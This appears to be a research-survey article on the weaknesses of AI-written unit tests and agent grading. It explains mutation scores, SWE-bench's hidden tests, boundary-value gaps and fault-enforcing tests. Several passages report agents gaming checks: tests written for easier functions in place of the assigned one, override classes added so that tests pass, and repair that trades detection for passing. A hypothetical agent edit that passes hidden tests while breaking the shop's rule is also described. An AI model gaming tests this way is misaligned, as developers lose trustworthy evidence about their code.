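# Where frontier language models fall short in software engineering, from unit tests to finished work

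## What is a unit test, and how is a good one recognised?

Language models can build whole programs from a written specification, but the tests they write from the same specifications miss many of the faults that researchers plant in the code. *TestSuiteBench* (Egashira, Mündler-Sasahara et al., 2026) measured both skills in six AI systems on 165 open-source applications. The programs the systems wrote passed 82% of the reference tests on average, while the tests from the best test writer, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, caught 55.5% of the planted faults.

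A unit test is a short program that runs one small piece of other code, usually a single function or class, on chosen inputs and checks the result. *Testing Overview*, Adam Bender's chapter on how Google tests its software, gives the simple example of a test that has a calculator subtract 5 from 2 and checks that the answer is −3. Programmers keep such tests next to the code and rerun them whenever the code changes, so a test can catch a fault that somebody else introduces years later. The collection of tests for a piece of software is its test suite.

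Unit tests commonly have three steps, which programmers call Arrange, Act, Assert. The test first sets up the input and whatever surroundings the code needs, then runs the code. Finally, it compares the actual result with the expected one, in a line called the assertion. The test passes if the comparison holds and fails otherwise. *Beyond Coverage and Mutation* (Shi, Luo and colleagues, 2026) organises its analysis of AI-written tests around these steps, because a test can fall short at each of them. It may use only ordinary inputs, never reach the code that handles errors, or check too little of the result.

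An assertion needs an expected value, and testers call the source of that value an oracle. It may be a written specification, a trusted older program, a calculation done by hand, or a person who knows the right answer. In *Large Language Models for Unit Testing*, a review of 105 papers, Zhang, Fang and colleagues (2025) use "test oracle" more narrowly for the assertion itself, and call the statements before it the test prefix. The wider sense helps distinguish a badly formed assertion from a well-formed one whose expected value is wrong, which is a problem with the oracle.

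Unit tests check the smallest pieces of a program. Scale Labs' *SWE Atlas*, a benchmark for coding systems, distinguishes them from integration tests, which check that several pieces work together, and from acceptance tests, which check the assembled application against what its users need. In an online shop, a unit test might check the function that calculates the shipping fee. An integration test would check that the basket passes that function the right total, such as the total after a discount and not before it. An acceptance test would place an order as a customer does and check the final bill. Unit tests are fast, and a failing one points to a small stretch of code, which is why Google aims for a mix of roughly 80% unit tests, 15% integration tests and 5% tests of the whole system. However, unit tests cannot show that two correct pieces fit together. The categories also lack sharp boundaries,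 since Google's guide to unit testing allows a "unit" to be anything from one function to several related packages.

### Coverage, mutants and validity: a worked example

Suppose the shop ships free when an order comes to 50 or more, and otherwise charges 5. In the programming language Python the rule takes four lines, and a test of it takes four more:

```python
def shipping(total):
    if total >= 50:
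        return 0
    return 5

def test_large_order():
    total = 80              # arrange
    fee = shipping(total)   # act
    assert fee == 0         # assert
```

A second test does the same for an order of 20 and expects a fee of 5. The oracle here is the shop's own rule.

One way to judge these two tests is by their coverage, the share of the code that they run. Tests that run 90 lines of a 100-line program have 90% line coverage. Branch coverage is the share of branches, the alternative paths out of each decision, that the tests take. Both orders run the comparison, then the order of 80 runs the first `return` and the order of 20 runs the second. Together the tests run every line of the function and take both branches, so line coverage and branch coverage are both 100%.

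Coverage records only that a line ran. If someone deleted both assertions, coverage would stay at 100%, but the tests could then fail only if the program crashed. Shi and colleagues likewise note that a test can reach full branch coverage without checking the actual result. Bender adds that when a team sets a minimum of, say, 80%, engineers tend to stop there. Low coverage is still worth knowing about, since a test cannot expose a fault in a line it never runs.

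Mutation testing measures more directly whether the tests would catch a mistake. A tool makes many copies of the program and deliberately puts one small fault into each. Each faulty copy is called a mutant. The tool then runs the test suite on every mutant. If at least one test fails, the suite has killed that mutant. If all of them pass, the mutant has survived, and the suite would also miss the same fault if a programmer introduced it by accident. PIT, a mutation-testing tool for Java, creates mutants using rules such as replacing `>=` with `>`, reversing a comparison, and adding one to a constant. These rules produce the four mutants of the shipping function below, among others. Bold type marks a wrong fee, which makes the test for that order fail.

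| Mutant | Order of 80 (correct fee 0) | Order of 20 (correct fee 5) | Order of 50 (correct fee 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free only above 50 | 0 | 5 | **5** |
| Comparison reversed: free below 50 | **5** | **0** | **5** |
| Fee changed from 5 to 6 | 0 | **6** | 0 |
| Free shipping changed from 0 to 1 | **1** | 5 | **1** |

The tests at 80 and 20 kill three of the four mutants. The mutant that ships free only above 50 survives because it differs from the correct program only for an order of exactly 50, which neither test covers. A third test, which checks that an order of exactly 50 ships free, kills it. Coverage was already complete without the third test, so it could not have shown that the test was missing.

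The table also shows that the choice of inputs matters more than the number of tests. The tests at 20 and 50 together kill all four mutants, so the test at 80 adds nothing against this set. Testers have long used a rule of thumb for choosing inputs, called boundary-value analysis, which is to test values at and around every limit in the program.

The mutation score turns the result into a number:

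**mutation score = mutants killed by valid tests ÷ all mutants**

For the first two shipping tests it is 3 ÷ 4, or 75%. With the third test it is 100%.

The formula counts only valid tests, meaning tests that pass on the correct program. As Google's guide points out, when a test fails, either the code or the test is wrong. Suppose a tester adds a test that expects an order of 80 to cost 7 to ship. It fails on the correct function and on all four mutants, so a naive count would include four kills by this useless test. Egashira and colleagues therefore discard every test that fails on the reference program before they count kills. They also run each suite three times on that program and drop flaky tests, meaning those whose behaviour changes from run to run.

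The validity rate is the share of generated tests that pass on the correct program. A suite made up of the two sound tests and the careless one has a validity rate of 2 ÷ 3, or 67%. Its mutation score is still 75%, not the 100% that the naive count would have given. A high validity rate is easy to get, however, because a test with no assertion passes on the correct program. Such a test also passes on almost every mutant, so a suite can have a validity rate of 100% and still detect very little.

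Mutation scores have limits too, partly because they depend on the choice of mutants. Add a fifth mutant to the example, one that gives free shipping from 49 upwards, and the score of the three-test suite drops from 100% to 80%, because only an order of at least 49 and less than 50 exposes the new fault. Some mutants behave exactly like the original program, so no test can kill them. PIT's *Basic Concepts* gives an example in which code sets a variable to 2 and then checks whether it is at least 1. Changing the check to "more than 1" has no effect on the program's behaviour. Unless someone removes these equivalent mutants from the count, even a perfect suite scores below 100%. Researchers also disagree about how closely mutation scores track the detection of real faults.

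### Coding agents and the hidden tests that grade them

A language model on its own takes in text and produces text. A coding agent is a language model that reads files, edits code and runs commands in a loop until it reports that the task is done. The loop depends on the scaffold, an ordinary program that surrounds the model and gives it tools, instructions and limits. *ForgeTrain* (2026), a paper on AI-driven software development, describes the model as acting through tool calls, which the scaffold turns into a development process. When the model requests a test run, the scaffold runs the tests and returns the output, which the model uses to revise its code.

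Many people say "harness" instead of "scaffold". Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* (2026) proposes using "scaffold" for the instructions and tool descriptions and "harness" for the loop that executes the calls, but notes that usage varies. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* treats the words as synonyms and explains that evaluating an agent always means evaluating the model and the scaffold together.

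*Inside the Scaffold* (2026), a study of the source code of 13 open-source scaffolds, found designs ranging from a fixed sequence of steps with no feedback to a tree search over alternative repairs. Scaffolds also change quickly. According to *Don't Blame the Large Language Model* (2026), an update to the scaffold can alter which tools are available, or when the loop ends, while the model stays the same. A score reported for a model is therefore, strictly, a score for that model in one version of one scaffold.

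Tests are also usually used to grade what an agent produces. In *SWE-bench*, Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) devised an influential way to find suitable ones. They collected about 90,000 pull requests, which are proposed changes to a codebase, from 12 popular Python projects. They kept those that had been accepted, resolved a reported issue and changed the project's tests. They then ran the tests with and without the developer's fix. A task stayed in the benchmark only if it had at least one fail-to-pass test, which is a test that fails before a fix or feature is added and passes afterwards. This left 2,294 tasks. *Knowledge-Centric Automated Issue Resolution* (2026), a survey of the field, lists several successors, some for other programming languages and some with longer tasks.

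The agent receives the issue text and the unrepaired code, but not the tests. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) explains that the grader then runs two groups of tests. The fail-to-pass tests show whether the edit solves the reported problem. The pass-to-pass tests, which passed before and after the developer's own fix, show whether the edit broke something unrelated. The agent gets credit only if every test in both groups passes.

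If the shop's code contains the first mutant, `total > 50`, a customer might complain about paying 5 for shipping on an order of exactly 50. The developer fixes this by restoring `>=`. The test at 50 fails before the repair and passes after it, so it is the fail-to-pass test, while the tests at 80 and 20 are pass-to-pass tests. An agent that made all shipping free would resolve the complaint and pass the test at 50, but it would fail the test at 20. Hiding the tests also keeps an agent from learning the three inputs and writing code that handles only those.

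But a hidden suite has the same weaknesses as any other. An agent that changed the line to `total > 45` would pass all three tests and get full credit, and the shop would lose its fee on every order of 46.

### When nobody reads the code

When people read code before it goes into use, tests are one of several safeguards. At Google, by Bender's account, at least one other engineer reviews every change. Good tests make this easier, because the reviewer can check that each case has a passing test instead of tracing it through the code by hand. The reviewer also reads the tests because, as Bender notes, there are no tests for the tests. If nobody reads what an agent writes, the test suite has to catch every fault a reviewer would have caught, even though nobody has checked the suite itself.

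This gets harder as the volume of code grows. Bender imagines a team of 100 engineers so good that each writes only one bug a month, and the team still produces about five new bugs every working day. Agents that write code faster than people can read it add bugs at an even higher rate, unless their error rate falls in proportion.

At one point in 2005, more than 80% of releases of the server behind Google Search contained faults that affected users and forced engineers to undo the release. The team's technical lead began to require tests with every code change, and within a year the number of emergency releases had halved, even though the number of changes kept rising. This is Google's own account of one team, with no comparison group, so the size of the effect is uncertain. The tests plausibly helped, because they ran continuously, whereas engineers had previously learned of many faults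 only when features stopped working for users.

Egashira and colleagues distinguish between AI agents copying existing kinds of software and inventing new ones. Agents have rebuilt a C compiler and a web browser with little human involvement, but an agent rebuilding an existing kind of program can check its work against test suites and working versions that people made earlier. A new kind of software has neither, so an agent working alone has to write the tests itself from a description in ordinary language. Those tests also influence when the agent stops, because once they all pass, it gets no sign that anything is left to fix. An agent that tested only orders of 80 and 20 could hand over a shop that passes every test but wrongly charges for an order of 50.

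## Do the tests that models write run, and what do they leave unchecked?

In 2024, many AI-written tests failed for reasons unrelated to faults in the code. *TESTGENEVAL* (Jain, Synnaeve and Rozière, 2024) tested ten language models on writing test suites for 1,210 source files from 11 large Python projects. OpenAI's GPT-4o did best, with average coverage of 35.2% and a mutation score of 18.8%. It wrote at least one passing test for 64.0% of the files, but the whole suite passed for only 7.5%, partly because a suite with dozens of tests is more likely to contain a bad one.

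On small, self-contained programs, the top models of the time reached nearly 100% line coverage. Files in a large project are harder to test because they depend on other files, and the test has to supply whatever the code needs to run. Programmers often use mocks, simple stand-ins for real objects such as a database connection. In one example from Jain and colleagues, the code under test compares two descriptions of a project's state. GPT-4o replaced both with mocks but did not account for an attribute that the code reads from one of them as soon as it starts, so the setup failed. Models also invented classes and imported the wrong ones. One test never finished because its mock kept supplying another object for the code to process. Across all ten models, the most common error was a test with no assertion.

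### Why tests do not run, and how far repair helps

Researchers at first tried to make up for such errors by building tools around the model. One tool cuts a function into slices and requests tests for each slice, while another shows the model which lines its tests have not yet run. Konstantinou, Degiovanni and Papadakis (2026), in *How well LLM-based test generation techniques perform with newer LLM versions?*, reran four of these tools with newer models on six complete Java projects and compared them with a plain prompt asking for tests. After the plain prompt, the model had up to five rounds to correct its work using the error messages.

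The plain method did best overall. With GPT-4o-mini it reached 50.0% line coverage and a mutation score of 33.8%, while no specialised tool exceeded 42.4% coverage or a mutation score of 28.4%. With DeepSeek V3 it reached 59.8% and 46.1%, although that model may have seen the projects during training. All the models in the comparison date from 2024. Many of the tests they wrote were still unusable. About 20% did not compile, meaning Java could not translate them into a runnable program, and over 40% did not pass.

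Later models do better, but unevenly. In *MultiFileTest*, Wang, Xia and colleagues (2026) had eleven models write test suites for 60 small projects, 20 each in Python, Java and JavaScript. Each project has several files that depend on one another. The table shows the percentage of projects for which the suite ran at all, before and after the model tried to repair it using the error messages.

| Model | Python | Java | JavaScript |
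|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 85 → 95 | 80 → 75 | 70 → 75 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 70 → 90 | 75 → 70 | 80 → 80 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 60 → 70 | 70 → 70 | 90 → 90 |
| OpenAI o1 | 65 → 70 | 60 → 85 | 95 → 65 |
| CodeLlama 7B | 60 → 5 | 0 → 0 | 85 → 35 |

Each language has only 20 projects, so a difference of five percentage points is a single project. The larger changes are meaningful, and some are for the worse. When o1 repaired its JavaScript suites, it cut them from about 39 tests per project to 20, and fewer of them ran. CodeLlama, a small and much older model, sometimes replied with written advice on fixing the errors instead of corrected tests.

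Most of the causes are simple mistakes. In Python, Wang and colleagues found wrong import paths, invented names and unmatched parentheses. Java's compiler also rejects tests that pass an argument of the wrong type or access a private member of a class. Badly built mocks caused errors in all three languages. A single mistake of this kind can stop every test in the file from running, including the correct ones.

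Doctoral students repaired these mistakes by hand, without changing the logic of the tests, to measure how much the mistakes had lowered the results. They changed only two to six lines per project on average. In Python, the line coverage of o1's suites rose from 56% to 88%, and the share of correct tests rose from 60% to 89%. Most of o1's apparent weakness in Python therefore came from a few bad lines. In Java, repairs raised Gemini 3.0 Pro's coverage only from 58% to 60%.

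Python, Java and JavaScript are among the languages that models have seen most. *XREPOTEST* (Le Quang, Cao Van and colleagues, August 2026) tested 14 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet, on 3,642 functions from real projects in five other languages: Rust, Go, Julia, PHP and Ruby. No model had a pass rate above 27% in any of the five, and on average only 57.4% of the tests compiled. In every language except Go, the most common failure was calling a function or class that does not exist or that works differently from what the model assumed. In Rust, 48% of all attempts failed this way.

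This setting was hard because the models saw little more than the function itself and had to guess at the rest of the project. When they could also read the surrounding file, Claude 4.5 Sonnet's pass rate in Rust rose from 12.8% to 21.2%, and GPT-5.2's in Go rose from 25.8% to 37.7%. In Rust, the share of attempts with invented calls fell from 48% to 36%, while the share with faulty logic or assertions rose from 26% to 31%. That second share rose because more tests got far enough for their wrong expected results to show.

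A coding agent can look up the rest of the project and run the tests it writes before handing them over. On a smaller sample of functions, Le Quang and colleagues compared single responses with tests written by Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. With the agent, the pass rate rose from 42.6% to 98.4% in Go and from 38.5% to 72.3% in Rust. In PHP it rose from 48.3% to 59.8%, but the agent often wrote passing tests for easier functions nearby instead of the assigned one. The share of PHP tests that directly called the assigned function fell from 98.9% to 27.6%, and coverage of that function fell from 50.4% to 17.1%.

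Konstantinou and colleagues found a similar side effect of repair. When a test failed, the models they studied sometimes added a new class to override part of the program instead of correcting the test. Such a test can pass while checking only the replacement code the model wrote. The researchers found extra classes or interfaces in 4% to 6% of the generated files, depending on the method.

Bekmyradov (2026), in *Evaluating the Effectiveness of LLM-Generated Unit Tests*, found the same tension in tests for SAP HANA, a large commercial database whose source code is private. When models were given compiler error messages, the share of test files that compiled rose two- to threefold within a few rounds, reaching up to 99% for GPT-5. But with further rounds, the models increasingly produced tests that compiled but detected less. The best mutation score on SAP HANA was 39.5%, while several models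 came close to 100% on LevelDB, a small open-source database. Models may have memorised parts of LevelDB during training, but SAP HANA is also far larger and more intricate, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of memorisation.

By late 2026, agents could usually write tests that ran, at least on open-source projects. In the benchmark by Egashira and colleagues, 88% of the agents' tests passed on the correct program. *Can Coding Agents Write and Transpile Unit Tests* (2026) compared three agents with human programmers on 240 projects in Python, C++ and Rust. On average, the agents' suites beat the human ones on the traditional metrics, though the agents did worse on larger projects and lagged behind in C++. Much of their lead came from writing more tests, and less of it from writing stronger ones. The human suites were probably less mature than those that large companies maintain.

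### Missing inputs and untested error handlers

A test suite can grow very large and still leave the same kinds of behaviour unchecked. Shi and colleagues looked for such gaps in October 2026 using ObligBench, their collection of 895 Java functions. The functions come from the most complex 5% of their sample and have a median length of 35 lines. Four models wrote tests for them: OpenAI's GPT-5.4, Google's Gemini-3.6-flash and Gemma-4-31B, and Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder-30B.

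Each model worked under four prompting strategies. In the simplest, it received the function and wrote the tests directly. In the planning strategy, it first listed the expected behaviour, inputs and error conditions. The third strategy added a round of feedback to the plan, telling the model which mutants its tests had failed to kill. The last used Panta, a separate tool that generates and repairs tests in a loop, limited here to a single repair. Running four models under four strategies on 895 functions produced 14,320 test files.

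Of these files, 19.7% failed to execute successfully. About half of those did not compile, and the rest crashed, ran too long or contained a wrong assertion. Another 7.5% were empty placeholders from Panta. The failures, the placeholders and a few unclassified cases made up 27.9% of the files and were left out of the rest of the analysis. Qwen3-Coder-30B lost 65.3% of its files, while GPT-5.4 lost 13.4%. Without Qwen, the overall loss would have been about 15%.

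The researchers then scored the remaining tests with three measures, one for each step of Arrange, Act, Assert. The shipping function from the previous section, with its tests at 80 and 20, shows how the measures work.

**Boundary-value adequacy** concerns the inputs. For each input to a function, a program draws up a list of values that the tests should try. Any number should be zero at least once and negative at least once. If the code compares the number with a limit, the tests should also try values below, at and above that limit. Text and lists should be empty once, and anything that refers to an object should be null once, which is Java's way of marking that the object is missing. The score for one input is

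**boundary-value adequacy = listed values that the tests try ÷ all listed values**

and the score for a function is the average over its inputs. The shipping function has one input and five listed values: zero, a negative number, and totals below, at and above 50. The tests at 80 and 20 cover two of the five, or 40%. Adding the test at 50 raises the score to 60%. The function would still charge 5 for an order of −10, and no test would raise the question of whether anyone intended that.

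**Control-flow adequacy** measures whether the tests detect changes to the paths through the code. The program forces each condition to be always true and then always false, and checks each time whether any test fails. It also empties each error handler (the code that runs when something goes wrong) and each default branch (the code for any case the programmer did not list). A condition earns half a point if the tests detect only one of its two changes. In the shipping function, the test at 20 fails if all orders ship free and the test at 80 fails if none do, so the two tests score 1 out of 1.

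**Oracle strength** measures how well the assertions detect wrong results. The program alters what the function returns, for instance by adding 1 to a number, or changes the type of error it raises. The tests get credit only if an assertion detects the change, not if they crash by accident. Behaviour that the tests never reach does not count against them here. The two shipping tests again score 1 because each compares the fee with an exact number, so their weakness lies entirely in their inputs.

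The AI-written tests showed roughly the same pattern. They supplied null in only 34.8% of the cases where it applied, negative numbers in 23.8% and empty values in 38.8%. These three categories made up three quarters of the values on the lists. Coverage of true and false was above 93%. Shi and colleagues suggest that models readily pick values they can take directly from the code, such as the two possible values of a true-or-false setting, but often miss values that are not given there.

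Tests can achieve full branch coverage without checking how a function handles null. If the function first checks whether a string is null or empty, one test with an empty string and another with a word take both branches of that check, but neither tries null.

The percentages probably overstate the problem somewhat. The measure requires a null test for every input that could be null, even when no caller would ever pass null. The analysis also could not determine the value of 29.3% of the arguments in the tests, and some of these may have been the values it counted as missing.

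Error handlers had the lowest average control-flow score, at 0.100, compared with 0.312 for default branches and 0.448 for ordinary `if` conditions. To test a handler, a programmer has to cause an error on purpose, for example by using a mock that reports a lost connection. The score may be low partly because some handlers only write a message to a log, and emptying them changes nothing that a typical test would check. An ordinary mutation score can easily miss this weakness. As the researchers had configured it, PIT produced mutants for only 45% of the handlers and 1.4% of the statements that deliberately raise an error.

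The assertions were stronger. Tests that reached a return value detected 84.2% of the changes to it. They detected 62.5% of changes to errors, often missing the rest because they accepted any kind of error. They were weakest on the contents of objects, where they detected 53 of 163 changes. Many of those tests confirmed that the function had returned an object without checking its contents closely.

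For GPT-5.4, the choice of prompt considerably affected the inputs but had much less effect on most of the paths. The table gives the model's scores out of 100.

| What the tests should exercise | Tests straight away | Plan first | Plan and mutant feedback | Panta |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Null input | 33 | 66 | 69 | 26 |
| Empty input | 49 | 40 | 55 | 32 |
| Value exactly at a limit in the code | 50 | 95 | 100 | 42 |
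| `if` conditions | 72 | 63 | 67 | 69 |
| Default branches | 36 | 34 | 35 | 43 |

Planning doubled GPT-5.4's coverage of null, presumably because the model had to list inputs before writing any tests. So at least some of the omissions come from what the model attends to, and a better prompt can recover them. Gemma's coverage of null rose less, from 22 to 33, but a plan also raised its score for `if` conditions from 22 to 58. No method helped much with error handlers. GPT-5.4 scored 11 with a plan, 13 with mutant feedback and 18 with Panta. None of the four models is a current flagship, and only Panta resembled an agent that runs and repairs its own tests, so the exact scores may not carry over to the strongest agents.

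Complexity does not fully explain the gaps. Shi and colleagues repeated the experiment with GPT-5.4 and Gemma on 700 simple functions with a median length of three lines. Negative and empty inputs were still among the values the tests most often left out. None of these functions contained error handlers, so the experiment could not show whether error handlers are easier to test in short code.

Human testers also tend to try the case in which everything works and neglect odd values and failures, a habit programmers call happy-path bias. Models may well have picked it up from the human-written code they learn from. Shi and colleagues did not measure the bias in people, because they had no human-written tests to compare. To keep the models from copying, they had chosen functions for which they could find no existing tests. They therefore showed that the models neglect unusual inputs, but not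 that the models do so more than a typical programmer.

### Finding the input that exposes a bug

Testing only ordinary behaviour would matter less if a model could find the unusual input that exposes a fault whenever it suspected one. *VIBEPASS* (Bansal, Jiao and colleagues, March 2026) tested this ability on 173 faulty programs that language models had written for programming-competition problems. Each program passed between 10% and 90% of the official tests. The researchers gave twelve models the problem and the faulty program, told them that it contained a bug, and asked for one input and its correct output. An answer succeeded if the faulty program failed the resulting test and a correct program passed it.

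On average, 86.4% of the inputs were valid (they obeyed the rules of the problem), but only 61.3% of the answers exposed the bug. The choice of input caused most of this gap. While 78.1% of all answers gave a valid input with the correct output, only 63.8% gave an input for which the faulty and correct programs produced different outputs. In the shipping example, a test with a total of 80 is valid but does not expose the faulty line `total > 50`.

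Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 exposed 79.8% of the bugs, while Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite exposed 26.0%. Models that were better at solving the underlying programming problems were not always better at exposing bugs. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 92.1% of the problems, compared with 73.7% for Opus 4.6, but exposed only 68.8% of the bugs.

In practice, nobody tells a tester that a program has a bug. When the models first had to decide whether the program was faulty, they judged correctly 71.4% of the time, and the share of cases in which they both recognised and exposed the bug fell to 49.9%. The benchmark measures reasoning on short competition programs. An agent that can run a program on thousands of inputs might do better, although everyday software rarely comes with a correct version to compare its output against.

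Bansal and colleagues also asked eleven of the models to repair the faulty programs. The models succeeded in 47.6% of cases without a test, but in only 41.6% when they first wrote their own. Salesforce's *VIBEPASS*, a company post about the research, attributes the drop to tests that miss the fault and lead the model to change the wrong part of the program. The paper's controlled comparison is consistent with this explanation, because the drop disappeared when the model's own test did expose the fault. In those cases the success rate was 64.2%, barely more than the 63.9% without a test.

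## Do the tests state what the code should do, or only what it does?

A test whose input reaches a bug exposes it only if the test also states the correct result. That result has to come from a source outside the code, called an oracle, because the code shows only what the program does, which may be wrong. Software researchers call the difficulty of finding an oracle the oracle problem.

Suppose the online shop's code again contains `>` instead of `>=`, so that an order of exactly 50 costs 5 to ship. A programmer who has not noticed asks a language model to test the function, and the model takes the expected fee from the code:

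```python
def shipping(total):
    if total > 50:      # fault: the shop's rule is 50 or more
        return 0
    return 5

def test_order_of_exactly_50():
    assert shipping(50) == 5
```

The test tries the one input that matters, an order of 50, and checks that the shipping fee is exactly 5. It passes today, so it looks like evidence that 5 is the correct fee. When someone corrects the function, the test will fail, and they will have to work out whether the new code or the old test is wrong. *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing* (Charoosaei, Richter and Papadakis, 2026) calls this a fault-enforcing test, meaning one that passes on faulty code and fails once the fault is corrected.

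A wrong assertion does less harm if it fails at once. Shi and colleagues traced 15.6% of the test failures in their sample to wrong assertions, and a developer would see those failures immediately. A fault-enforcing test gives no warning because it passes on the faulty code. Precise assertions were the strongest part of the tests in that study, but they don't prevent this problem, because an assertion can specify a wrong value as precisely as a right one.

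Developers sometimes want a test that copies the code's behaviour. A regression test records what a program does now, so that a later change cannot alter it unnoticed. EvoSuite, an older test generator for Java, bases its assertions on the program's current behaviour, which works as long as that behaviour is correct.

### How often generated tests lock in a fault

In October 2026, Charoosaei and colleagues measured what happens when the code's current behaviour is wrong. They took 145 pull requests developers had merged into SciPy (scientific computing), Qiskit (quantum computing) and pandas (data analysis), three large Python projects. They treated the merged code as correct and made 60,780 mutants of it, each with one small fault in or near the functions the pull request changed.

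The researchers discarded any of these mutants that a project's own tests caught, on the assumption that developers would not have merged such a fault. About 31,500 mutants remained. To filter out equivalent mutants, the researchers gave a language model up to eight attempts per mutant to write a test that passed on the correct code and failed on the mutant. It succeeded for 17,538 mutants, which became the faults in the study.

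Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, then wrote regression tests for the faulty code. It saw the code from before the pull request, the faulty code from after it, and the diff between them, but never the correct version. It had up to six turns to revise each test until the test ran the changed lines and passed on the faulty code. If the test still failed after six turns, the researchers kept the last attempt that ran those lines. They ran the resulting 16,416 tests on both versions of the code and sorted them by outcome.

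| Class of test | On the faulty code | On the correct code | SciPy | Qiskit | pandas |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fault-revealing | fails | passes | 2.6% | 2.4% | 4.8% |
| Fault-enforcing | passes | fails | 16.9% | 8.4% | 16.9% |
| Weak | passes | passes | 64.6% | 69.5% | 41.4% |
| Invalid | fails | fails | 15.9% | 19.7% | 37.0% |

In the shop example, a test that expects free shipping on an order of 50 reveals the fault. A test that expects a fee of 5 on that order enforces the fault, because it would fail if the code were corrected. A test that expects free shipping on an order of 80 is weak, because the faulty and correct versions both ship that order free. A test that expects a shipping fee of 7 on an order of 80 is invalid, because neither version should charge it.

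There were between 3.5 and 6.5 fault-enforcing tests for every fault-revealing one, depending on the project. The exact shares are uncertain because they varied widely between pull requests. For SciPy, the 95% confidence interval for the share of fault-enforcing tests is 8% to 26%. However, fault-enforcing tests were more common in all three projects, and in 92 of the 145 pull requests, at least one generated test enforced a fault.

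Between 37% and 57% of the fault-enforcing tests required the code to raise an error. In one SciPy example, the fault reversed a check for a missing optimiser, so calling the function with its default settings raised an error. The model wrote a test that required this error. A human tester would probably have asked why the default settings should fail.

The researchers next followed 2,480 pairs of a fault and its enforcing test through each project's later pull requests, for a median of four to nine months depending on the project. They put the same fault into every later version and reran the test. By the end, 83% to 91% of the tests still enforced their fault. Nearly all the rest dropped out because developers had rewritten the faulty lines. A generated test ended up detecting the fault in only seven pairs, each time through an accidental crash.

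This persistence is less surprising than it looks from the percentages, because nobody in the simulation edited the tests or repaired the faults. The result shows that during ordinary development, tests that enforce a fault rarely stop doing so by accident, but it does not show how long they would last once users began to complain.

Charoosaei and colleagues also simulated 246 project histories in which faults accumulated in one codebase, up to 24 at a time. At the end, generated tests enforced 83% to 92% of the faults. The developers' own suites detected 14% of the faults in Qiskit, 21% in pandas and 30% in SciPy. These figures are minimums, because some developer tests failed only when all the faults were present, and the researchers could not attribute those failures to a single fault. Counting all those failures would raise the range to 34% to 57%. The developers' suites were also at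 a disadvantage because the researchers had chosen faults that those suites initially missed. The researchers describe the simulation as a deliberately harsh stress test.

### How much of the result comes from the acceptance rule?

Much of the imbalance comes from the rule that accepted tests must pass on the faulty code. Such tests cannot reveal the fault, so they can only be weak or fault-enforcing. The fault-revealing tests in the table are those the model failed to make pass within six turns. The ratio is therefore poor evidence of how many faults Claude Haiku 4.5 would find if asked to look for them.

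Charoosaei and colleagues acknowledge this, but reply that they took the rule from existing tools, which repair or discard tests that fail on the code they are given, and that this practice is the risk they set out to study. Taking expected results from the code is also common. *Large Language Models for Software Testing* (2025), a research roadmap, reports that 75% of the model-based methods it reviewed for generating oracles use the program under test as an input, while only 30% use a specification and 20% use documentation.

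*Evaluating and Mitigating the Misguidance Effect of Buggy Code* (Zhao, Zhou and Cohen, 2026) shows how much difference the rule makes by counting every test, whether or not it passed. The experiment used Defects4J, a collection of real Java bugs with a faulty and a repaired version of each program. Eleven models from 2024 and 2025, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude 4 Sonnet and Grok-4, wrote tests for 318 methods (functions that belong to a class), once from the faulty code and once from the repaired code.

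When the models saw the faulty code, 3.84% of their tests enforced the bug and 2.98% revealed it. This ratio of about 1.3 to 1 is far below those in the regression-testing study. The comparison is rough because the studies used different languages, models and kinds of fault, but the acceptance rule probably explains much of the difference. It does not explain the whole problem, because the models also seem to have followed whichever version of the code they were shown. When they saw the repaired code instead, only 0.46% of their tests enforced the bug and 8.51% revealed it.

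One of the bugs was in a method that checks whether two pieces of text are equal. Java can store text in several kinds of object, and the method should treat "abc" as equal to "abc" even when the two are stored in different kinds. The faulty version returned false when the kinds differed, and a model that read this version wrote a test that passes only if the method returns false in that case.

Greater ability did not prevent this problem. Reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering, wrote more bug-enforcing tests from faulty code than the other models did (4.61% against 2.94%). Models with a high share of revealing tests when given repaired code also tended to have a high share of enforcing tests when given faulty code (correlation 0.72). A model that reads code more accurately may also reproduce its errors more accurately. Neither study tested the flagship models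 of late 2026, so it is unclear whether they are less likely to treat faulty code as correct.

### Signs of intent in names and comments

Researchers had already found that older models judge assertions partly by what the code does. Konstantinou, Degiovanni and Papadakis (*Can we find bugs using LLM-generated oracles?*, 2024) showed GPT-3.5-turbo, GPT-4o-mini, DeepSeek V3 and Codestral a piece of Java code with an assertion and asked whether the assertion was correct. GPT-4o-mini accepted correct assertions 60% of the time when the code was also correct, but only 47% of the time when the researchers had planted a fault in it. For DeepSeek V3, the rate fell from 55% to 39%.

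The models also used names as clues. Replacing descriptive test and variable names with labels such as `test0` and `var0` lowered GPT-4o-mini's accuracy from 62.5% to 47.1%. A test name like `shouldThrowForExistingPath` describes part of the intended behaviour, so the model can compare the code with it.

Comments can provide similar evidence. Bodicoat, Jahangirova and Terragni (2025), in *Understanding LLM-Driven Test Oracle Generation*, describe a bug in which a comment specified a deep copy, one independent of the original, but the copy shared some of the original's contents. They gave GPT-4o-mini and StarCoder, both older models, 36 real Java bugs with the test input that exposed each one, and asked only for the assertions. The assertions correctly distinguished the faulty version from the repaired one in 54% of runs when the models could read the whole class, and in 40% when they could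 read only the faulty method.

These experiments supplied the test input, but a tester normally has to find it as well. *How effective are traditional test criteria at detecting bugs* (Hamidi, Konstantinou and colleagues, 2026) measured finding the input separately from detecting the fault. Five models, including GPT-5-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, wrote solutions to Python exercises, and the researchers selected 6,066 faulty ones whose errors were relatively hard to expose. On average, AI-written test suites contained an input that made the faulty program behave differently from the correct one for 32% to 39% of the faults. They detected only 1% to 2% of the faults, because their assertions accepted the wrong behaviour or failed for some other reason. The procedure may also have contributed, since the generator normally lets a model revise tests that fail, and a test that had caught a fault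 could lose its correct assertion.

### Taking the expected result from the requirements

If faulty code misleads the model, one remedy is to hide the code. Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026), in *On the risk of coding before testing*, tried this with the same five models. The tests detected about 14% of the faults when the model wrote them in a conversation that already contained the task description and its own faulty program, and about 25% when it wrote them in a fresh conversation from the description alone.

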